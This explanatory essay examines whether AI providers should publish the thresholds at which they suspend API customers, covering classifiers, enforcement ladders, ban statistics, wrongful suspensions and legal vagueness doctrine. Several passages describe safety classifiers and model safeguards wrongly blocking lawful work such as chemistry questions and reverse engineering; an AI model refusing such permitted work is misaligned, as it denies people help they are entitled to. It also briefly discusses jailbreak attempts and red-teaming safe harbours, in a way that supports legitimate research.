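# Should AI providers disclose the thresholds at which they suspend customers for breaking usage policies?

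## What is a suspension threshold, and what do AI providers say about theirs?

Companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) run large AI models on their own computers and sell access to them. Much of that access goes through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A business or developer that uses a model this way is an API customer. A tutoring firm, for example, might send every question its pupils type to a provider's model and show them the answers under its own brand. The pupils are the end users, and the provider usually cannot tell who they are because it sees only requests from one account.

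A suspension threshold is the number, rate or severity of suspected violations, over a given period, at which an AI provider suspends a customer's account. Each provider publishes a usage policy, a list of permitted and prohibited uses, and reserves the right to cut off customers who break it, but providers mostly do not publish their thresholds. A customer with a million end users can be nearly certain that a few of them will try something forbidden, and OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, warns of this.

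Customers who want to know the threshold can appeal to fair notice, the principle that people should be able to know in advance what will get them penalized. Providers can argue that publishing a threshold invites gaming, in which customers change what the provider measures without changing the conduct the rule is meant to prevent. For example, if the limit is 100 suspect requests a week, a misuser who knows this can send 99.

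### From one request to a suspended account

Suppose that a pupil of the tutoring firm asks which household chemicals explode when mixed. The firm's software sends the question to the provider, where a classifier, an automated system that scores how likely a request or response is to break the usage policy, gives it 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) The provider's cut-off is 0.8, so the system attaches a flag, which marks that single request as a suspected violation. If the pupil was revising for a test on laboratory safety, the flag is a false positive, meaning a flag or suspension for conduct the policy allows. The model may answer or refuse, but the flag can be recorded either way.

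The provider then adds this flag to the others from the same account. The total can be a count, a share of all requests, or a weighted score in which a request for nerve agent recipes counts more than an insult. The provider also needs a time window, since any account that runs long enough will accumulate flags.

A threshold's unit affects which customers get suspended. Suppose the tutoring firm sends two million requests a month and one in 2,000 is flagged, for a total of 1,000 flags. Another customer sends 500 requests and gets 100 flags. A limit of 500 flags a month suspends the tutoring firm but not the other customer, even though a fifth of that customer's traffic looks like abuse. A limit of 5% of requests does the reverse. A provider that published a number without its unit and time window would therefore tell customers very little.

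When the tally crosses a threshold, the provider takes a step on its enforcement ladder, a sequence of consequences such as a warning, a delay, a block on one end user, suspension and termination. Each step can have its own threshold. Some material can lead to action whatever the tally. Amazon may block a single request in which it detects apparent child sexual abuse material and report it to the authorities, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page in the guide to the service through which AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells access to models.

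Microsoft gives the fullest public account of the whole process, for the service that offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Classifiers assign severity levels to harmful text and images in the model's inputs and outputs. A second system scores the customer's pattern of use for frequency, severity, trend and signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (tricks to get a model past its safeguards). Another AI model then reviews the case by default, and Microsoft employees review harder cases. Microsoft emails the customer only after the review has confirmed what the company calls "a threshold of abusive behavior."

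By this description, the score triggers a review that can correct it, so no customer is suspended automatically because of a count. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the equivalent page for the Gemini API, describes a similar process in which a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity" may go to authorised staff for manual review. If these companies published a number, it might well be the threshold for review rather than suspension. By contrast, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, which covers a sister service to Bedrock, describes detection as fully automated, with no human access to what customers send.

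The suspension process can also depend on how much data a customer lets the provider keep. Microsoft allows some customers with confidential material to opt out of data storage and human review, though automated review may continue. If a customer's traffic suggests severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask them to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of later throttling or suspension.

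### Whose flags go into the tally

An API account combines the activity of everyone who uses the customer's product. If one of a tutoring firm's 50,000 pupils spends an evening trying to get bomb-making instructions, the resulting flags count against the firm's account. The usual remedy is a per-user identifier, a stable code sent with each request so that the provider can act against one end user instead of the whole account.

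OpenAI calls its version a safety identifier. It recommends the identifier for products in which individuals interact with a model, but does not require it. It asks customers to hash the username or email address, which scrambles it so that the code does not identify anyone. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the extra safeguards around models that the company rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity, shows the identifier's benefit most clearly. If suspicious activity "exceeds defined thresholds" and the customer has sent no identifiers, OpenAI may revoke access for the entire organisation. With identifiers, it may instead revoke only the affected user's access, after human review and warnings.

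The protection is limited, because an organisation can still lose access after repeated violations, even if OpenAI has blocked individual users. OpenAI also states in its general guide that it cannot currently unblock an identifier. A customer could presumably give a wrongly blocked pupil a new code, but OpenAI asks customers to prevent blocked users from returning on a new account, and the two cases would look much alike to an outsider.

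Anthropic is less strict about user identifiers. Its *API Safeguards Tools*, a page of advice for customers, makes passing them on optional and says that doing so lets the company "more precisely pinpoint violations". The page doesn't promise that Anthropic will count flags separately for each user. It also advises customers to warn, throttle or suspend repeat violators themselves, in addition to Anthropic's own enforcement.

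Microsoft gives customers a dashboard that shows how many requests its filters have blocked, at what rate and in which categories of harm. For customers who send user identifiers and set up a database, Microsoft adds a list of potentially abusive end users, with each user's abuse score between 0 and 1, its trend, and the number and share of abusive requests. None of the five providers' other documents comes as close to letting a customer track its own count of flagged requests. However, the dashboard does not show the threshold at which Microsoft would act, and the abuse scores apply to individual end users, not to the account that Microsoft would suspend.

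### Five things a provider could disclose

People who ask for "the threshold" may be asking for any of several pieces of information:

- the conduct rule, meaning what the usage policy permits and prohibits;
- the enforcement ladder, meaning which consequences follow in which order, how much time a customer has between them, and how to appeal;
- the numerical threshold, meaning how many flags, at what rate or severity and over what period, move an account up a rung;
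- the detection signals, meaning the features of content, behaviour or identity by which the provider recognises a violation;
- the reasons in a particular case, meaning what the provider tells a customer about the requests that led to a warning or suspension.

A provider can publish any one of these without the others. The reasons go to one customer after a suspension, whereas any misuser can look up a published rule or number. The items affect each other's usefulness. A limit of 500 flags a month is of little use to a customer who cannot see which requests were flagged, and it is less useful to a misuser for the same reason.

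All five providers publish their conduct rules. Amazon Bedrock customers have to follow more than one set, because Amazon also enforces the terms of the outside companies whose models it sells.

The steps leading to suspension differ much more between providers. OpenAI's are the most specific. For a single end user, it may begin by holding back a response while it runs further checks, and after a "high confidence" violation it blocks that user's identifier. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, "usually seven days", the organisation loses access to the model. In its cybersecurity checks, OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access restored before "the 7-day period ends", so seven days there appears to be the length of the suspension rather than the time allowed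 to avoid one.

Google lists four possible steps for the Gemini API: an email to discuss the customer's use, temporary usage limits, temporary suspension, and, as a last resort for serious violations, account closure. It gives no timetable for these steps. Microsoft typically gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Similarly, on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's separate service for enterprises, failure to address the behaviour, or recurring or severe abuse, may lead to suspension or termination. Amazon says it may email customers to ask about their use of Bedrock, and may suspend those who break the terms or don't reply.

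Anthropic lists the consequences of breaking its usage policy but doesn't say in what order it applies them. The policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, allows it to throttle, suspend or terminate access and to block or modify the model's outputs. On its help page, Anthropic says it sends warnings, includes "repeated violations" among the grounds for a ban, and says it can put a whole organisation on hold for "unusual activity", after which a member may request a review.

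None of the five providers publishes a numerical threshold. Anthropic comes closest to describing the kind of threshold it uses. It says that warnings to API customers are linked to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". So there is more than one threshold, and violations are counted across the whole account. "Ongoing" suggests a running total, but Anthropic doesn't state the period it covers.

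OpenAI uses "threshold" in three ways within a few lines. It sorts individual requests into "risk thresholds", which are bands of severity. It has a "time threshold" of seven days. It also acts when an organisation "hits high thresholds repeatedly". The suspension threshold itself is the number of times this must happen, which OpenAI gives only as "repeatedly". A help page on its additional checks confirms that OpenAI keeps a tally. What a user sees depends on the request and on recent activity in the account, and OpenAI quotes an older wording of the message that refers to "multiple flags".

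The figures in these documents are mostly about storage. Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect violations. Amazon keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models, and all traffic to some of Anthropic's, for up to 30 days. These periods limit how far back a reviewer can reread what a customer sent, but not necessarily how far back the provider counts flags, since it could delete the text of a request and keep the record that it was flagged.

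OpenAI also warns that its enforcement criteria may change with real-world usage and new models. It says its cybersecurity safeguards "are still being calibrated", so legitimate security work may occasionally be flagged. Any number it published now might soon be out of date, which makes promising a fixed figure unattractive, but a company could still publish a figure with its date and revise it later.

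Every provider describes its detection signals only in general terms. Google names categories that its automated systems scan for, including harassment and dangerous content. OpenAI singles out risky biology and chemistry, and separately cybersecurity, but doesn't describe what makes a request in those fields suspicious. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* mentions detection models that flag content. Microsoft's list of frequency, severity, trend and intent is the most informative because it shows that persistence, as well as content, counts against a customer, but it omits the weight given to each factor.

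OpenAI promises the most explanation for a suspension. It says the notice should include the reason and the next steps, and that customers can appeal through a link in the same email. In *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, OpenAI says it can give "more actionable feedback" about violations to customers who send identifiers, so the quality of the explanation depends partly on what the customer has supplied. Google commits to providing an appeal link whenever it contacts a customer about a suspension or closure. Anthropic offers an appeal form, and an email address for appealing warnings, but doesn't describe what a notice contains. These commitments are voluntary and separate from whatever the law requires.

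The reason a provider gives for a block can be uninformative. In a May 2026 thread on Microsoft's support forum, a customer reported an error message about unusual behaviour. After checking with the product team, Varshney (2026), a moderator for Microsoft, replied that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the resource. Varshney added that such blocks can follow from "repeated requests, high frequency calls, or activity that may trigger safety or policy checks". The first two are not violations, and Varshney did not tell the customer which of the three applied. This is one forum reply and may not be typical of the emails that Microsoft sends.

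| Provider | Conduct rule | Enforcement ladder | Numerical threshold | Detection signals | Reasons in a particular case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public | Warning, throttling, suspension, termination; no stated order | No figure; "ongoing thresholds" across the account | Detection models, in general terms | Appeal form; no stated content for notices |
| OpenAI | Public | Delay, block on one user, warning email, usually seven days, loss of access | No figure for flags; "high thresholds repeatedly" | Risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity | Reason and next steps in the notice; appeal link |
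| Google (Gemini API) | Public | Email, usage limits, temporary suspension, closure | No figure | Categories of content | Appeal link on suspension or closure |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Public | Email, usually a chance to remedy, suspension or termination | No figure; "a threshold of abusive behavior" | Frequency, severity, trend, intent; no weights | Email with the determination |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Public, plus model makers' terms | Request for information, suspension | No figure | Automated detection, in general terms | Possible questions by email; no stated reasons |

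### What outside researchers have measured

The most systematic evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual scorecard run from Stanford University. It scored 13 developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most AI products) on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. The average total was just under 41, down from 58 a year before, although the researchers had changed most of the indicators and several of the companies. Usage policies were one of the higher-scoring areas, with an average of 69%.

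The five indicators in that usage-policy score cover who may use the model, which uses the policy allows, how the developer enforces the policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules vary by region. Anthropic earned all five points. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM and Writer each earned four, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI each earned three. Meta earned two. Microsoft declined to take part.

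Every company received the points for permitted users and permitted uses, so we can infer some of the enforcement results from the total scores. Anthropic disclosed both its enforcement process and statistics on how often it enforces its policies. The five companies with four points must have disclosed at least one of the two. Meta disclosed neither to the index's standard. OpenAI and the others with three points may have earned their third point for either kind of enforcement disclosure or for regional differences.

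Such scores can go out of date quickly, and OpenAI now publishes more than its 2025 score suggests. In 2024, the company explained that GPT-4 users who repeatedly sent violating prompts could expect a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. Wan and colleagues found the equivalent document for a later model, o3, "much more sparse" on enforcement. But OpenAI added the process with the warning email and the seven days when it introduced GPT-5, which came out after the model that the index assessed.

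The index does not require developers to disclose the level at which a customer loses access, which is how Anthropic could earn full marks without giving a figure. The indicator on process covers the methods a developer uses to enforce its policy, and the indicator on frequency covers statistics such as totals of enforcement actions. The "risk thresholds" that 7 of the 13 companies disclosed are levels of danger at which a developer would add safeguards to a model or hold back its release, not levels at which it would suspend a customer. The 2025 edition also dropped the earlier indicators on justification and appeals, so it no longer scores what companies disclose about explaining their decisions or hearing appeals.

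That edition, published in December 2025, is the latest. A newer review from Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, covers a related topic, and this one includes Microsoft. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 documents to see how 13 providers report on the effects of their models, including incidents and policy violations. They found that a few leading companies had begun to settle what to share and how, while the rest were slow to follow. They also found that the public now knows a fair amount about how people use these models, but not how common harms and serious incidents are.

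## Why would API customers need to know the threshold?

A tutoring firm that builds its product on a provider's model has to decide how strictly to screen its pupils' questions without knowing how many flags would get its account suspended. Critics of such arrangements often appeal to the rule of law, the ideal that people with power should act through settled, public rules and not at their own discretion. Philosophers developed this ideal for governments, so applying it to a software company requires a further argument. API customers also have practical reasons to want to know the threshold, because they answer for the conduct of people they do not control.

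### The argument from the rule of law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller describes a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex decides every case ad hoc, keeps his rules secret, applies them to past conduct, writes them unintelligibly, makes rules that contradict each other, demands the impossible, changes the rules constantly, and enforces rules other than the ones he announced.

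API customers need to know the threshold because they cannot prevent every violation. A firm with 50,000 pupils cannot stop every one of them from typing a question about explosives. It can only keep such questions rare. If the provider counts each one against the firm, the only standard the firm can meet is a number or a rate, which the provider withholds. This is a better argument than the usual objection to secrecy, which providers can answer by pointing to their published usage policies. The published rule also differs from the one enforced, which is the last failing of King Rex, the lawmaker in Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law*. The policy forbids all violations, but the provider tolerates some in practice, so a customer who has studied it closely still does not know the rule that will decide its case.

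The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Authority of Law* (1979), derived a similar list from the idea that law has to be able to guide people's behaviour, so that they can plan their lives around it. According to Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Raz wanted laws to be prospective, open, clear and relatively stable. He also wanted limits on the discretion of police and prosecutors, because a clear statute guides nobody if officials decide unpredictably when to apply it. A provider that doesn't disclose its threshold has the same kind of discretion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, people can use public rules as a "framework for their plans and expectations", a benefit that a business would recognise.

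Nicolas Suzor, an Australian legal scholar, extended these values to private platforms. In *Digital constitutionalism* (2016), a draft of an article that appeared two years later, he argued that contract law cannot adequately express people's concerns about how platforms use their power. He proposed judging platforms by rule-of-law values such as transparency, predictability, procedural fairness and consent. In *The responsibilities of platforms*, he analysed the terms of service of fifteen of the largest English-language social media platforms and found that every one gave its owner "broad, unfettered discretion".

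The Santa Clara Principles, which a group of civil society organisations and academics published in 2018 and revised in 2021, turn similar values into practical demands. They ask online platforms to publish figures on the accounts they suspend, tell each user the reason for a suspension, and offer an appeal. The 2021 version adds that users should be able to understand when a company will suspend an account. The Principles do not ask for a numerical threshold, and they allow exceptions to individual notice, for example for spam, phishing and malware, as long as the company states them in its rules.

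### Answering for other people

Suzor and the Santa Clara Principles deal mainly with people who lose an account over their own posts. An API customer can lose its account over something one of its users typed, although per-user identifiers reduce this risk.

Employers can face the same problem with their staff. In April 2026, a worker at an agricultural technology company, posting as alpinisme, wrote in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that about 70 colleagues had woken up to find their Claude accounts suspended. The worker wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the suspensions, and concluded, "We can't know and can't avoid it." Anthropic has not confirmed this report, and the employer may have broken a rule that the worker did not know about.

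A customer that doesn't know the threshold also can't tell how much screening it needs to do. Suppose the tutoring firm can run its filter at either of two settings. The lenient one leaves 300 flags a month and turns away one lawful question in 1,000, while the strict one leaves 60 flags and turns away one in 50. The lenient setting is enough if the provider suspends accounts at 500 flags a month, but the firm needs the strict one if the threshold is 100. A firm that doesn't know the threshold will probably choose the strict setting. The provider may welcome the extra caution, since some of it stops real abuse, but pupils revising for chemistry exams will lose answers to lawful questions because of a limit that may not exist.

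### How many flags a lawful business collects

Flags pile up even when nobody breaks a rule. Take a customer that sends 100,000 requests a day, all of them lawful, and a classifier that wrongly flags 0.2% of lawful requests. (These numbers are illustrative too.) The classifier is right 99.8% of the time, and the customer still collects 200 flags a day. What happens next depends entirely on the threshold:

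| Suspension threshold | Result for a customer with an average of 200 false flags a day |
|---|---|
| 500 flags in a month | Suspension on the third day |
| 220 flags in one day | Suspension on about one day in twelve, by chance |
| 250 flags in one day | Suspension about once in eight years, by chance |
| 1% of requests | No suspension, since only 0.2% of requests get flags |

The two daily limits are based on the assumption that false flags occur independently, in which case the daily total stays between about 172 and 228 on 95% of days. But real flags cluster, because thousands of pupils may ask about the same reactions in the week before a chemistry exam, for example. The customer could then be much more likely to reach a limit of 250.

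Now suppose 50 of the 100,000 requests do violate the policy and the classifier catches 95% of them. It flags about 48 violations and about 200 lawful requests, so about 81% of the flags are still false. The small error rate produces most of the flags because lawful requests outnumber violations by about 2,000 to one.

This limits what a conscientious customer can achieve. If it found and blocked all 50 violations itself, its daily total of flags would fall only from about 247 to 200. If the limit were 180, it would also have to turn away lawful questions just because they resemble forbidden ones. If the limit were 300, it could keep its account without blocking anything. A customer could tell which case it was in if it knew the threshold and could count its own flags. Among the five large providers, only Microsoft comes close to letting it do that.

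The example applies most directly to a provider that suspends customers based on a raw count of flags. A provider that gives serious flags more weight, or has staff read the requests before it suspends anyone, can discount many false flags. Microsoft describes a process of this kind. The customer then depends on how well the reviewers do their job, which it also cannot observe.

### Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals

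Nobody outside the providers knows how often they suspend the wrong customer, but Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier rows below come from the January 2026 edition of the same page and from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

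| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Neither the figure of nearly 11% in the final column nor the 0.4% of all bans that were reversed is an error rate.

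The 0.4% leaves out wrongly banned users who never appealed. In the latest period there was about one appeal for every 29 bans. Many who didn't appeal presumably ran throwaway accounts and knew they would lose, but others may have been legitimate customers who gave up. The 11% covers only people who appealed, who are not a random sample of banned users. If wrongly banned users are more likely to appeal, the share of mistakes among all bans is lower than 11%. Appeal outcomes are also an imperfect guide to whether bans were right, since Anthropic might reverse a justified ban out of leniency or uphold a mistaken one.

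Besides business customers, the totals also include consumer accounts and people whom Anthropic banned for breaking its rules on supported countries. The two pages from 2026 list the consumer terms, the commercial terms and the region policy as grounds for action, whereas the two from 2025 mention only the usage policy, so the first two rows may count fewer kinds of ban than the last two. Anthropic gives no separate figure for API customers and does not say whether a ban on an organisation with 60 users counts once or 60 times.

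Reversed bans are common in absolute terms, at about 42,000 in six months, but an API customer can't work out its own risk of one from these figures.

### Suspensions that providers reversed in 2026

Some wrongful suspensions are unrelated to any threshold. OpenAI wrote on its status page that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", and that it was restoring them. Pulsetic's outage log entry, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), records the incident as lasting 2 hours and 42 minutes on 5 June. Publishing a threshold would not have helped the people affected by this technical fault.

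Appeals may not catch such faults. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that they were still suspended. Someone replied that OpenAI might have processed the appeal before rolling out the wider fix.

On 23 October, OpenAI banned a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse". By his account, he had only been reverse engineering the software on his own Samsung television to see how it worked, and had never used OpenAI's models to build hacking tools. Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 that reproduces the email.

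OpenAI's email did not explain what had triggered the ban. But Koebler (2026), in *Reverse Engineer Anything*, quotes OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni, who wrote that blocks on reverse engineering were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and that OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, its coding tool. If the ban was also accidental, the researcher would have learned little from a flag count and needed a more accurate classifier, or at least a clear public statement that the work was allowed.

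The case of Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, bears more directly on thresholds, although it involved staff accounts rather than an API product. In April 2026 Anthropic shut down more than 60 of the company's Claude accounts. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the notice, in which Anthropic cited "a high volume of signals" and said its team had reviewed them. Anthropic did not tell Belo how many signals there were or which rule was at issue. It restored access after 15 hours, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) could not establish whether it did so of its own accord or because of the bad publicity. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, called the shutdown a false positive, which Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed publicly. If he is right, the team's review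 failed to catch the error.

Complaints from API customers are harder to check. In the forum post *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, Sungat (2026), a developer in Kazakhstan, reports that OpenAI never named a violation and refused an appeal within a day. In *Urgent Help*, an undated post on the same forum, a business with more than 50 employees said it was at a standstill after OpenAI cut off its API access with a generic message about a policy violation. The business later wrote that OpenAI had traced the problem to a compromised key, the code that identifies an account's requests. The flags may have been correct, because a thief could have used the key to send forbidden requests. A running count of flags might have alerted the business to the theft before OpenAI cut off its access.

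When providers don't explain their decisions, customers guess. On 8 November 2026, many people complained online that OpenAI had closed their accounts, some without an email. OpenAI had made no statement, and 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese report from the same day, lists the theories in circulation, from a crackdown on resold API credits to a newly hired executive.

Three weeks later a developer lost a Google account while trying to use the company's AI coding app, and many others concluded that they could lose their email by using Gemini. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google then said its anti-hijacking systems had banned the account by mistake. Google also said that its standard response to misuse of Gemini is to warn the user and then disable only that service. By then, some developers had announced that they would not use Gemini with their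 main accounts.

### Researchers who test the models

People who study whether a model will help with dangerous tasks have to send requests that classifiers tend to flag. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that fear of suspension and legal action discouraged this work. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, which they called a legal safe harbour, and to protect those researchers' accounts, which they called a technical one. To keep people who misuse models from claiming the same protection, they suggested that independent institutions could vet researchers, or that companies could commit to a transparent appeals process.

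A safe harbour of this kind depends on who the researchers are and how they behave. Publishing the number of flags that triggers a suspension would be a poor substitute. Researchers could plan their tests to stay under the limit, but a serious test might need thousands of forbidden requests, and people misusing the API could plan around the limit too.

In 2025 Longpre and another group of colleagues broadened the proposal to include standard reports of flaws in AI systems and company programmes for receiving them. The log4j case suggests that the original worry was still justified in late 2026, at least in computer security, since OpenAI made its correction only after the ban and a public argument. Providers have sometimes become more open under pressure. In June 2026 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make Claude Fable 5's safeguards on the development of frontier language models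 visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," said a spokesperson, who warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. These safeguards limited what the model would do and did not suspend anyone, but visible ones at least let researchers know when they have hit a restriction.

Mistaken enforcement can also undermine its own purpose. Koebler reports that people who use AI for reverse engineering are moving to models they can run themselves, where no provider can monitor or suspend them.

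### Objections

One objection is that AI providers, unlike governments, sell a service to businesses that have accepted their terms, and a shop may turn away a customer without publishing its reasons. Suzor answers that contract terms are a poor check on companies that set rules for very large numbers of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes access to the law as a protection against abuses of private as well as public power. This answer is weaker for API customers than for the social media users Suzor had in mind. Many API customers are companies with lawyers, their losses are mostly commercial, and the largest may be able to negotiate their own terms.

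Raz's later work also makes the analogy harder to draw. In *The Law's Own Virtue*, Raz (2018) revised his earlier view and argued that the rule of law requires governments to show an intention to protect and advance the interests of the governed. A provider has no such general duty to its customers. It also has to consider the people whom a misuser might harm, and they may be better off if the threshold stays secret. The rule-of-law argument therefore gives providers a reason to be predictable, but it doesn't give customers a right to know the threshold. Fuller's critic H. L. A. Hart regarded the eight principles as little more than advice on making laws work. Even so, the advice is useful here, because a provider that wants its customers to screen their traffic properly has to give them some idea of what proper screening involves.

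Some critics reply that unhappy customers can go elsewhere. Molina drew a similar lesson from Belo's suspension, "Never put all your eggs in one basket", but he also pointed out that using several AI platforms raises training costs and scatters conversation histories. An API customer may find it easier to keep a backup, because its software can send requests to a second model if the first provider suspends it, though it has to test its product on both. A backup makes a suspension much less damaging, but customers still have no way to choose a more predictable provider, because none of the five large ones publishes a numerical threshold.

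The most serious objection is that customers need to know only the rules. Drivers know the speed limit, and nobody thinks the police owe them the exact speed at which an officer will pull them over. Someone who wants to know how many violations a provider will overlook may be planning to commit them. This objection holds for a customer that controls its own conduct, but not for the firm with 200 false flags a day, which is like a driver who keeps to the limit and gets a ticket whenever a faulty camera has gone off often enough. It also fails for a firm whose pupils break a rule despite its best efforts to enforce it.

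Such firms might not need a public number, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Friedrich Hayek came to doubt that written rules make decisions more predictable, and preferred principles that emerge from a series of judgments. A provider could follow that approach by publishing anonymised cases with its reasons. It could also warn each customer privately, share the flagged requests and allow time to respond. OpenAI's usual seven days are a step in this direction. Such a warning would have been more useful to Belo than a published threshold.

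But a warning arrives only after a product is running and has built up flags. A firm that is still choosing its filter, or deciding whether to build on the model, needs to know at least whether the limit is closer to fifty flags a month or fifty thousand.

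## Does the legal doctrine against vague laws cover enforcement thresholds?

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The doctrine rests on the constitutional rule that the government may not take away life, liberty or property without due process of law. It binds governments and not private companies, so an API customer could not use it to overturn an AI provider's usage policy. It is still a useful analogy, because judges have spent more than a century deciding how much people need to know about a rule before the state punishes them under it. Customers can draw good arguments from these decisions against broad usage policies, but much weaker ones against hidden thresholds.

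### Notice and arbitrary enforcement

Police in Jacksonville, Florida, once arrested four people driving from a restaurant to a nightclub and charged them with "prowling by auto". The city's vagrancy ordinance covered "rogues and vagabonds", "habitual loafers" and people who strolled around without a lawful purpose, but did not mention prowling by car. Officers charged another man with loitering in a driveway, although they admitted he was standing there on their orders.

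In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the city's vagrancy ordinance because it failed to give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibited and encouraged arbitrary arrests. The Court did not think sensible policing could make up for these defects. It quoted President Franklin Roosevelt, who had vetoed a vagrancy bill for the District of Columbia and did not accept that people should trust officials to use such a law only in proper cases. An AI provider that asks customers to trust its reviewers offers much the same assurance.

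However, the doctrine does not require a law to set a numerical limit. In April 1969, about 200 people demonstrated outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over its treatment of Black students. A court fined one of them, Richard Grayned, $25 for breaking a city ordinance against wilful noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court called the vagueness question close but upheld the ordinance, which did not specify how much disturbance was too much. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language", and that people could judge a disturbance by its effect on normal school activity.

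A provider could cite this ruling to argue that it, too, may leave the quantity unspecified. But the demonstrators could see whether pupils were crowding the classroom windows, while most API customers cannot see how many flags they have. Marshall also warned, in the customers' favour, that unclear laws lead people to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to. The tutoring firm does this when it chooses its stricter filter because it doesn't know the limit.

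The doctrine also limits the discretion of those who enforce the law. Between 1975 and 1977, police in California stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times under a law that required people who wandered the streets to identify themselves. Prosecutors charged him twice and won one conviction. The state's courts had interpreted the law to require "credible and reliable" identification, but nobody could say what qualified. The state's lawyers suggested that a jogger without papers might satisfy the law by giving his name and address, or might have to answer questions about his route, depending on the officer. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) because it gave the police almost complete discretion. The Court said the need for "minimal guidelines to govern law enforcement" was a more important part of the doctrine than notice.

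By this reasoning, even a secret threshold has some value. If a provider's staff must wait for 500 flags before suspending anyone, they can't suspend a customer over a single request they happen to dislike. But the guidelines the Court had in mind were ones a legislature writes into law, where the public can read them and a judge can check whether the police followed them. A secret threshold restrains staff only if someone inside the company enforces it. Courts may also see little of such discretion, since most of Lawson's stops never led to a charge.

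### Uncertainty about the measure and the limit

The ruling closest to an API customer's situation concerned prison sentences. Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a felon, which normally carried at most ten years in prison. Federal law raised the minimum to 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or serious drug offence. The law counted any felony that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury" as violent. One of Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. To decide whether this offence was violent, judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate its risk, and could not consider what he had done with the gun.

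In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court found it unclear both how to measure the risk and how much risk was enough. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the combination made the law too unpredictable and arbitrary. The Court had interpreted the clause in four earlier cases and taken a different approach each time.

An API customer similarly doesn't know how the classifier measures a violation or how many flags lead to a suspension. But the analogy is imperfect. Scalia distinguished the imaginary "ordinary case" from real conduct, to which judges can apply an imprecise standard without the same difficulty, and a classifier scores real requests. More importantly, nobody knew how much risk made a felony violent, whereas a provider with a threshold of 500 flags knows its threshold exactly, so the threshold is secret but not vague. Fuller's King Rex kept some rules secret and made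 others unintelligible, and correcting one of these faults doesn't necessarily correct the other.

Three years later the Court applied the same reasoning to deportation. James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines, had two burglary convictions, and the government wanted to deport him under a similarly worded clause about crimes of violence. It argued that a weaker test should apply because deportation is a civil matter. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), five of the nine justices found the clause too vague. Four of the five rejected the weaker test because deportation is such a severe penalty.

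The fifth justice, Neil Gorsuch, went further and saw no reason to require less clarity in civil cases generally, since civil penalties can be harsher than criminal ones. He asked why a law should have to be clearer to deport someone than to strip a person of "a business license essential to his family's living". He also objected to leaving police and prosecutors with "the job of shaping a vague statute's contours through their enforcement decisions".

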